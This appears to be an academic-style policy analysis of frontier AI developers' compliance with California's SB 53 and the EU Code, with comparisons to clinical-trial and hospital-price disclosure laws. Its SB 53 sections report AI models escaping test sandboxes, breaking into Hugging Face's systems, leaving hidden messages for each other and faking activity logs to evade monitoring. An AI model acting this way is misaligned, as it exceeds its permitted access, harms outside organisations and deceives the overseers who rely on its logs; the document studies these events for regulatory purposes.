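The study compares companies' earlier promises with their later ones. The Midas Project's complaints concern substantive compliance, meaning whether companies kept their promises. The complaints are allegations, and OpenAI denies having broken the law. Some evidence about the companies' conduct is favourable. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models scheme against their developers.

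The February 2026 complaint depends on the meaning of one table row in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The row covers models with "High" cybersecurity capability, such as those that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Under safeguards, OpenAI listed protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition.

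The neighbouring column, which describes the danger, does contain one. It warns that a model could get round OpenAI's monitoring if it combined cyber skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of steps, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this alone required the misalignment safeguards. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give that impression. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

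The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better than OpenAI's does, since OpenAI could easily have included the condition there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous, according to Nolan. But another entry in the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability in any of the main risk areas. If every model with High cyber capability already needed the safeguards, that entry would add little for cybersecurity, although it would still matter for biology.

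OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts' judgement supported this, but it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the model could carry out a severe attack without human direction, though it doesn't prove that it could.

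If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI had probably not met the requirement. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it admitted that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card, so the main issue was whether it had done what the framework required.

The episode closely resembles the first half of Edelman's account. In the second half, officials accept the company's reading. There is no evidence yet on whether that has happened here, because the Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

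### Google's Deep Think update

A week after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

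When the Midas Project asked for those evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had conducted further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch, according to Gallagher. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

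If that inference is right, Google may have published its transparency report a week late, which would be a formal failure. Google may still have kept its framework's substantive promise to carry out an evaluation, since it says it did so. The scores and dates make the inference plausible but don't prove it, because a company can also improve a reasoning mode without replacing the underlying model.

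### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. All three came out after the Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out the tiers.

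OpenAI had instead published ratings under the Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cyber rating for Astra. The company said it was confident in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements.

Whether this was a breach depends on what OpenAI had promised to publish. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI reviews the risk tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It also says that OpenAI records its assessment results in a model report, which the framework equates with SB 53's transparency report, and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere. It does not expressly promise a published tier for every model, and it says that OpenAI uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

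The complaint is weak for harmful manipulation, because the framework has no tiers for that category. It is also fairly weak for cybersecurity, since anyone who compares the two documents can see that a "critical" model would belong in Tier 3. It is stronger for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating and readers cannot work out the tier. That omission was also conspicuous so soon after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

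OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long sections on whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring, and includes results from Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the card also describes a system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project objects that readers still can't tell whether these measures are the ones OpenAI's framework requires for a model of Astra's tier.

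On the public evidence, this allegation mainly concerns formal compliance. A court might decide that the system card's discussion of loss of control satisfies SB 53's rules on transparency reports. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reviewed the tiers internally before releasing the models. If it didn't, the allegation would become substantive.

Publishing the tiers would help readers less than the complaint implies. Forlini describes each tier as having its own safeguards, but the framework does not list safeguards by tier. OpenAI promises only to tailor its safeguards to a model's capabilities "as appropriate". Even if OpenAI had placed Astra in Tier 3 for loss of control, readers would not know which safeguards that required.

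## How specific a legal duty must be to be carried out

The disputes over OpenAI's risk tiers and the wording of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex both arose from loose drafting, which suggests writing duties more precisely. Top-down scholars once listed clear objectives among the conditions for carrying out a law. Bottom-up scholars doubted that legislatures could write laws that clear, or that precise wording would stop companies and officials from interpreting them. In the summer of 2026, California applied one of SB 53's more precise provisions to a break-in by OpenAI's models and concluded that the company had nothing it was required to report.

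### Sabatier's concession

By 1986 Sabatier thought that he and Mazmanian had put too much weight on clear and consistent objectives. Critics had objected that very few programmes have them, and Sabatier accepted that experience had proved the critics right, both for new programmes and for those that had been running for a decade. Most laws pursue several aims that partly conflict.

He suggested a looser test, which he called an "acceptability space". An evaluator sets a range of tolerable results for each aim, then checks whether the programme's results fall within every range. For SB 53, the aims might be to inform the public, protect trade secrets and leave developers free to innovate. The act could pass this test even though legislators never ranked these aims.

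Sabatier still thought that a statute's legal structure, including its choice of agency and its sanctions, strongly affected results. His concession was about a statute's aims, and a statute with muddled aims can still contain an exact deadline or a precise definition.

### What precision buys and what it costs

The legal scholar Colin Diver argued in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) that a well-drafted rule needs three qualities. It is transparent if everyone concerned understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if following it produces the conduct its makers wanted.

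Improving one quality of a rule often damages another. Diver's example was a rule to keep dangerous pilots from flying commercial aircraft. A ban on flying after age 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some safe pilots and lets some dangerous younger ones fly. A ban on anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the purpose well as written, but two officials could apply it to the same pilot and disagree. The regulator could also publish long tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors. The tables might be clear and fit the purpose well, but people would struggle to use them.

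In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when officials work out what the law requires. With a rule, they do most of that work before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves much of it to whoever judges the conduct later. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write and less to apply, so precision is more worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

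Suppose a state could write an exact incident-reporting rule for $600,000, and each later decision about whether an event is reportable would cost $10,000. A vague standard would cost $100,000 to write but $60,000 per decision, because lawyers and experts would have to argue each case. After ten decisions, the total cost of each would be the same, $700,000.

| | Exact rule | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|
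| 4 decisions | $640,000 | $340,000 |
| 10 decisions | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| 40 decisions | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| 40 decisions, with a new rule needed after every 4 | $6.4 million | $2.5 million |

The last row matters most for AI. Forty decisions would normally justify a rule, but not if the technology changes so fast that each version is obsolete after four. The invented figures also leave out the cost of wrong decisions, so a cheap rule that misses a dangerous event could end up costing far more than the figure in either column.

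Part of Kaplow's case for rules is weaker for frontier developers. He expected ordinary people to obey rules more reliably because they can learn what a rule requires without expensive advice, but frontier developers already employ lawyers. Precision may help their engineers more, who make many small decisions about testing and releases without asking anyone.

### Goal, procedure, trigger and evidence

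A law can be specific about the result it requires, the steps a company must take, the event that triggers a duty, or the record that shows whether the company has complied. Legislators can be specific about one of these and vague about the rest.

| | What it settles | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What result is good enough | Defines catastrophic risk in numbers but sets no acceptable level | Risk must be "acceptable", by criteria that the signatory writes and justifies |
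| Procedure | What the company must do | Ten topics to address, by methods the developer chooses | Measurable risk tiers, safety margins and external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Trigger | When a duty starts | Mostly exact: computing, revenue, deadlines, death or injury | Exact deadlines that vary with the type of harm |
| Evidence | What record the company must produce | Published documents and short incident reports | A detailed report to the AI Office that justifies the release |

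According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In July 2025 the committee had amended an earlier draft to make developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. Officials could have checked this yes-or-no answer much more easily than a description of an "approach", but the disclosure isn't among the ten topics in the final act.

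### "Best practices" and "state of the art"

SB 53 and the EU Code both set out how developers' frameworks should relate to good practice elsewhere in the industry, but they word these similar duties differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws on both texts and marks which passages come from each.

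| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" the matter | Signatories "commit to adopting" a framework |
| Object | "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" |
| Benchmark | What the industry already agrees on | "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" |

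Under SB 53, the Attorney General could prove a violation by showing that a framework never mentions standards or best practices. But if a developer writes that it "considers relevant standards where appropriate", it has described its approach, and the state would have great difficulty proving a violation. If the developer instead says that it follows a particular standard, the state could compare the company's conduct with that standard.

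The Code imposes a far more demanding duty, because a weak framework is itself a failure to comply. But the Commission would have to establish what the state of the art was on a particular date and that the signatory was behind it. Experts could reasonably disagree about both. METR's draft follows the Code's structure closely, but METR said it did not believe the draft was state-of-the-art, so following the structure does little to show that a framework meets the standard.

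The Commission can use a vague standard to challenge a company in private, ask for more information and press for changes, without having to prove a breach first. California's Attorney General has no similar role in reviewing frameworks, so vague wording is less useful to the state.

### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53's four categories

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. Published accounts describe no deaths or injuries, and OpenAI said it had found no sign of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

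SB 53 requires a developer to report only an event that falls into one of four categories.

| Reportable event | Did it happen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No | The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but no published account puts the harm near the level of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
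| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No | No reported injury, whether or not OpenAI had lost control |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | The answer depends on the purpose of the test and on how much the incident revealed about the risk |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their recent incidents voluntarily. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI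 company reportable".

Snow was plainly right about three of the categories, and nobody needed technical expertise to see it. OpenAI had lost control of its models in an ordinary sense, but the company's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, said the term has both technical and legal meanings and declined to classify the incident. This didn't affect the result, because without an injury OpenAI would have owed the state no report in that category even if it had admitted losing control completely.

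The deception category is harder, and Snow did not discuss it. METR, which investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, found that the models had left hidden messages for one another. Mission Local reports that they also faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes a system that lies about its safety controls during routine testing as an example of a reportable event. On that reading, an event during a test can still be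 reportable.

The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could point out that the models had completed an attack on a real company without human direction, and that Snow described this and the other recent incidents as the first confirmed cases of their kind. OpenAI could answer that it had switched off safeguards that protect its public products, and that the models had been looking for answers to a test. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the incident met the standard.

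Snow may not have addressed the question because METR's report did not appear until late August. But Newsom's order of 18 September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*) still treated the incident as not covered by the law. The order proposed, among other things, updating the definition to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", in the words of TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

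The definition is also less accessible, in Diver's sense, than its exact wording suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists only three of the four categories, omitting deception, and KQED's summary omits it too. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, applied the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds to loss of control, although that category requires only a death or a bodily injury. If a law firm, a newsroom and a committee chair can make such mistakes, some engineers probably will too.

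The injury requirement was easy to apply, but it excluded the incident, and would have done so even if the models had broken into 30 companies. That was the wrong result if the purpose was to alert the state to dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt. Still, the episode is poor evidence that vaguer wording works better, because only the vaguest category could have covered the incident, and there is no public sign that officials or OpenAI used it.

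### Whether the gap was deliberate

Legislators may have wanted the state to receive reports of only the worst events. The act concerns catastrophes, and an emergency office that was told of every security lapse could miss the important reports. The spokesperson's statement fits this explanation.

Other evidence points to a broader purpose. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the reporting system would ensure that "severe or high-risk events" were tracked, and an event can be high-risk without hurting anyone. A State Senate press release from Wiener about an earlier draft gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injury. Wiener also told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so.

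Officials are also unlikely to receive too many reports at present numbers. California has referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. If developers reported 60 incidents a year and each took an official a week to review, the two employees the governor proposed for the Office of Emergency Services could handle them with time to spare. That would change if companies began reporting thousands of minor faults.

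A severity threshold also limits what the state can learn from the annual incident summaries that begin in 2027. If few events qualify, the first summary will contain little about how models fail, even after a year of conspicuous failures. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the reporting portal had received anything, Snow described the office's discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not confirm any reports.

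The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured, so it would probably cover an attack like this one. A trigger can therefore be exact about timing and also cover more events than California's does.

### Writing a better trigger

The monitoring duty OpenAI proposed in August would cover model conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Legislators could also use OpenAI's wording to decide which incidents developers must report. The governor's order instead used the term "loss of control".

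Testing both against three incidents from 2026 shows what each would miss.

| Incident | OpenAI's wording | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Covered | Covered |
| Another unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Probably not covered, since the published account mentions no breach of anyone else's security | Covered |
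| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests that were wrongly connected to the internet | Probably covered | Unclear |

The Anthropic case could be called either a loss of control or an accident caused by people. The company's Kyla Guru told legislators that Claude had not broken out of anything. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the connection open, and the real organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets.

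OpenAI's wording accurately describes its most embarrassing incident but does not cover the other one it disclosed that week. Definitions written around the latest scandal often have this problem. Legislators could cover all three incidents by requiring a report whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission or enters an outsider's system without authorisation, regardless of the harm. Officials could apply either condition without first agreeing on what "control" means.

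A better definition of an incident would not extend mandatory reporting to models below the act's computing threshold. For those models, a developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report incidents, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section. Guru said that one model involved in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold was still right.

SB 53 provides for updates to its terms, but that process may not cover the faulty definition. When Governor Newsom signed the act, he said the Department of Technology would recommend updates to "the law" every year (Governor of California, 2025). The Assembly committee described the department's role more narrowly, as advice on which developers the act should cover. On 18 November 2026 the state published separate recommendations, including broader incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor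 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators would have to enact them, so correcting the definition will take much longer than discovering the fault did.

### The specification gap

Research on related laws, which make AI companies describe their training data, offers a more systematic way to find such faults. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what companies would have to disclose to achieve it.

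They take each purpose of a law, work out the least information that would serve it, and compare that with what the law requires. California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires a developer to state whether its data include personal information, which gives consumers a rough idea of the company's practices. But a woman who wants to know whether the developer used her blog would need a way to search the data, and even a clear and true statement would not give her that.

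The same method works for SB 53's incident reports, which must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the purpose is to learn from failures, officials would also need to know what caused the event, how long it went unnoticed, which safeguards were active and what the developer has changed since. A developer could provide all four required items accurately and still leave the state unable to tell whether the same thing might happen at another company.

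The summaries of risk from internal use have a similar weakness. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information developers should disclose about models they use internally. The Code is slightly more specific than SB 53 because it requires companies to describe how they use a model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If a signatory failed to mention that it had used a model to evaluate that model's successor, the Commission could point to the omission. A Californian official could show that a quarterly summary was late, but would find it hard to show that it contained too little information.

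Charnock and colleagues suggest questions that would narrow the gap, such as how long a developer's models usually work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that some answers would reveal commercial secrets, and recommend giving those only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

This kind of argument can show that a disclosure is too weak for its purpose, but not that companies would obey a stronger duty or that officials would use the results. Its conclusion also depends on which purpose the analyst chooses. SB 53's incident reports have a large specification gap if the state wants to study near misses, and a much smaller one if it only wants prompt notice of disasters. Shen and colleagues add that legislators don't always have to demand more disclosure, because better technical methods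 might let outsiders verify a claim without seeing all the data behind it.

### The case for flexible frameworks

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, argues for leaving developers some freedom. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies have most of the relevant expertise, so the report favours letting them design their own safeguards and having others verify the results. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be as it implements the act.

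Benchmarks show how quickly a precise procedure can go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test a model's research and programming skills. But they warn that the most capable models may be approaching the top of the scale, where scores are no longer very informative. If a 2025 statute had required these tests, developers might soon have been reporting exact scores of little use. This is the situation in the last row of the cost table, where the state has to keep making new rules.

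A flexible law can still produce precise duties if developers write them. METR's model framework includes a risk tier for any model that can solve hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. It also suggests running lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles. Neither threshold appears in SB 53 or the Code. If a large developer adopted them in its framework, California law would require it to follow them, and it could revise them faster than a legislature.

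Developers have little legal incentive to make exact promises, and xAI has already dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. California's November recommendations would address this by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Those standards could strengthen the weakest frameworks, but they might also weaken some stronger ones, as may have happened when Microsoft cut how often it reviews its framework to SB 53's minimum of once a year.

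The argument for flexibility is strongest for procedures, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for dangerous abilities. It is much weaker for incident triggers, because the state can ask developers to report that a model has entered another company's network without first settling any scientific question. The Carnegie report similarly defends flexible frameworks while urging California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Evaluations of management-based regulation in other industries provide more evidence on whether flexible plans change what companies do.

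### Evidence that would settle the matter

Some developers report incidents to both California and the European Commission, which allows a useful comparison. Suppose that in 2027 a developer notifies the Commission of several break-ins by its models, and none of them appears in California's summary. Because the company and the events are the same, the different reporting triggers would be a likely explanation. The Commission's power to impose much larger fines could also explain the difference.

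California could run a cleaner test by changing the incident definition but not the penalties. Officials would need to apply the old and new definitions to the same list of events, including any that auditors or journalists discovered later, because simply counting reports before and after the change wouldn't account for models that may misbehave more often as they become more capable. The results would support the top-down view that better drafting improves compliance if developers reported nearly all the events that clearly met the new definition, and the bottom-up view if developers found reasons why most of the events didn't qualify.

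Illinois's audits from 2028 could show whether developers keep the precise promises in their frameworks more often than the vague ones. Auditors would have to record which tests staff ran, on which models, and whether they finished them before release. Counting breaches would be misleading, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

Even then, developers probably make their most precise promises about things they already do. A state requirement that applied to every developer would avoid this problem. Researchers could check whether companies that had not been running a required test started doing so, and whether the results ever delayed a release.

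## Whether companies file required disclosures when enforcement is weak

California's Attorney General may not have enough staff to notice when companies fail to file required reports. Becker's deterrence model, taken alone, predicts that a company will skip any filing that costs more than the expected penalty. Scholars who emphasize duty and reputation expect many companies to file anyway. Edelman's account suggests that their filings will look adequate but contain little information.

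SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but several older laws also require organisations to publish information by a deadline and carry penalties that officials seldom impose. The best evidence comes from American rules on clinical trials and hospital prices, because outsiders can count how many organisations have published the required information.

### Clinical trial results

Drug companies have a reason to withhold unfavorable trial results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within one year of the last participant's final check on the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

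For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the act covered. A regulation published in 2016 settled most of these disagreements by setting criteria that anyone can check against the registry. The first results required under it were due in January 2018. Since then, the duty to report has been clear, the fine for not reporting has been large, and most breaches have been visible in the registry.

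*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined the 4,209 trials in the registry that were due to report results by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and for 2,686 (63.8%) when late reports are included. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4%.

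DeVito and colleagues thought that the poor compliance probably reflected a lack of enforcement. Their data can't be used to test this directly, because enforcement was weak for every sponsor, but compliance still varied. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. Sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those in the bottom quarter. For example, if sponsors in the bottom quarter reported 20% of their trials on time, those in the top quarter would report about 75% on time.

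Reporting rose sharply as the deadline approached, especially among companies, which suggests that the law influenced sponsors even without fines. But once a trial's results were overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave them unreported. This may be because companies that miss the deadline have more often decided not to publish, rather than missing it through disorganisation as a university might.

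*Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors*, a study of trials of one class of diabetes drugs, found higher compliance. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered (88%), compared with 177 of the other 687 trials that had reached the same stage (26%). The law probably explains some of this gap, but the two groups of trials may also have differed in other ways, such as who paid for them.

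The FDA's maximum fine has since risen with inflation to $14,724 per trial per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A year's delay could cost a sponsor about $5.4 million. The agency has relied heavily on letters. In March 2026, it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty, according to an FDA press release. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* describes the letters as an extra chance to comply before the agency considered further action. In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

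In an internal count before the March letters, the FDA found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that should have had them. The equivalent figure in 2019, from DeVito and colleagues, was 36.2%. If the two counts are comparable, the share of trials with results rose by less than seven percentage points in six and a half years. The counts may not be fully comparable, because the 2019 one left out trials whose legal status depended on confidential information that the FDA can see.

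Sponsors must have known that someone might notice overdue results. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by sponsor and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. DeVito and colleagues hoped that this kind of public audit would help, and it may have, but many sponsors evidently tolerate being listed.

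### Hospital prices before and after the fines rose

Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to post their prices online. They must publish both a file that computers can read, which includes the prices negotiated with each insurer, and a simpler display of prices for services that patients can plan in advance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, enforces these requirements.

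In 2021, the maximum fine was $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, regardless of a hospital's size. From January 2022, CMS could fine hospitals $10 per bed per day, with a minimum of $300 a day and a maximum of $5,500 a day. A hospital with 30 beds or fewer faced the same maximum as before, while one with 550 beds or more faced a fine of about $2 million a year.

Kong and Ji (2023) used the increase in penalties as a natural experiment in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*. They checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again in December 2022, and counted a hospital as compliant if it had posted a file of negotiated prices. Compliance rose from 70.4% to 87.7%.

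Between 30 and 550 beds, the fine increased with hospital size, and so did the improvement in compliance. Among smaller and larger hospitals, where an extra bed didn't affect the fine, Kong and Ji found no significant relationship between size and improvement. This makes it more likely that the fines had an effect, and less likely that larger hospitals improved faster only for unrelated reasons, such as better computer systems.

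Kong and Ji estimated that raising the maximum annual fine by $500,000 had a modest effect, increasing hospitals' compliance by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.2). The average increase in the maximum fine was about $401,000, which explains about 13% of the 17.3-point rise in compliance. Their model implies that compliance would have risen by around 15 points even at hospitals whose fines stayed the same.

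The 13% figure may understate how much enforcement mattered. CMS issued its first two fines, totaling $1.2 million, in June 2022, and these could have shown every hospital that CMS was serious. Kong and Ji compared hospitals with larger and smaller increases in their potential fines, so they couldn't measure an effect that was the same for all hospitals.

CMS also contacted many hospitals without fining them. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, counted reviews of 1,746 hospitals from 2021 to 2023. CMS took action against 1,287 of them, usually starting with a warning that gave the hospital 90 days to fix the problem. It fined 14, about 1% of those it acted against, but a hospital with missing prices could expect officials to keep asking about them. This is close to the responsive regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

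Estimates of compliance with the hospital rule vary widely, mainly because researchers and officials have counted different things:

| Who counted | When | What counted as complying | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS officials, cited by GAO | February 2021 | Meeting both the file and the patient-display requirements in full | 27% |
| CMS officials, cited by GAO | November 2022 | The same | 70% |
| Kong and Ji | December 2021 | Posting a file with negotiated prices | 70.4% |
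| Kong and Ji | December 2022 | The same | 87.7% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General | Report from late 2024 | Meeting both sets of requirements | 54% |

The last estimate comes from *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, an audit by the Office of Inspector General of HHS, the department that includes CMS. The office examined a sample of 100 hospitals and found that 37 had failed at least one requirement. After adjusting for how it chose the sample, it estimated that 46% of the 5,879 hospitals subject to the rule were not complying. Because the sample was so small, this estimate is much less precise than Kong and Ji's.

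Any compliance rate for SB 53 will have the same problem. Counting every published framework will give a higher figure than counting only those that cover all ten topics.

The gap between the hospital estimates is also consistent with what Kong and Ji call "quasi-compliance", in which a hospital posts prices where few people can find them but may still do enough to avoid a fine. According to GAO, about a third of the enforcement cases that CMS had closed by May 2024 involved hospitals with no price file, and more than 40% involved files that lacked some of the required kinds of price. Such partial filing fits Edelman's account better than a simple choice between obeying and ignoring the law.

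Researchers disagree about why some hospitals did not comply. In *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations*, Hao, Rathi and colleagues (2026) followed 2,464 hospitals from early 2022 to late 2023 and found that those serving more disadvantaged patients complied less. Noncompliant hospitals also charged less for six of ten cancer operations, which makes it harder to argue that hospitals were hiding high prices. The researchers suggested giving struggling hospitals technical help.

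Kong and Ji thought a lack of resources was an unlikely explanation, because hospitals had had two years to comply and 82% of those with 30 beds or fewer had done so. But small hospitals aren't necessarily poor, so both explanations could be right for different hospitals. A lack of money or technical staff would not excuse a frontier AI developer.

Health insurers must publish similar price files under a separate rule and can be fined $100 per enrollee per day for not complying. An insurer with 100,000 members could therefore owe $10 million a day, compared with $5,500 for the largest hospital. *Understanding health care price variation* reports that nearly all insurers posted files and links this to the heavy fines. But it also reports that researchers struggled to combine the data, partly because insurers had obscured them.

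### New York City's hiring law and null compliance

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

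In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found that only 18 (4.6%) had posted bias audits. The low number may not reflect widespread disobedience, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to post. Outsiders usually can't see how an employer makes its decisions, so they can't tell whether one that posts nothing is breaking the law or exempt from it, a problem Wright and colleagues called "null compliance."

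The city's definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors. If two companies buy the same software to score applicants, the one that ranks candidates mainly by score needs an audit, but the one that tells its recruiters to give the interview slightly more weight may not. A job applicant can't tell from their websites whether the second company is exempt or breaking the law.

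The compliance rate is the number of covered employers that posted an audit divided by the number that should have done so. Wright and colleagues could count the first number but not the second. If all 18 employers that posted audits were covered, the same observation would be consistent with very different rates:

| Employers actually covered, out of 391 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
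| 100 | 18% |
| 391 | 4.6% |

Employers also have reasons to decide that they are exempt. An audit costs money, and an unfavourable result could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The employers that post audits may therefore be the ones that expected good results.

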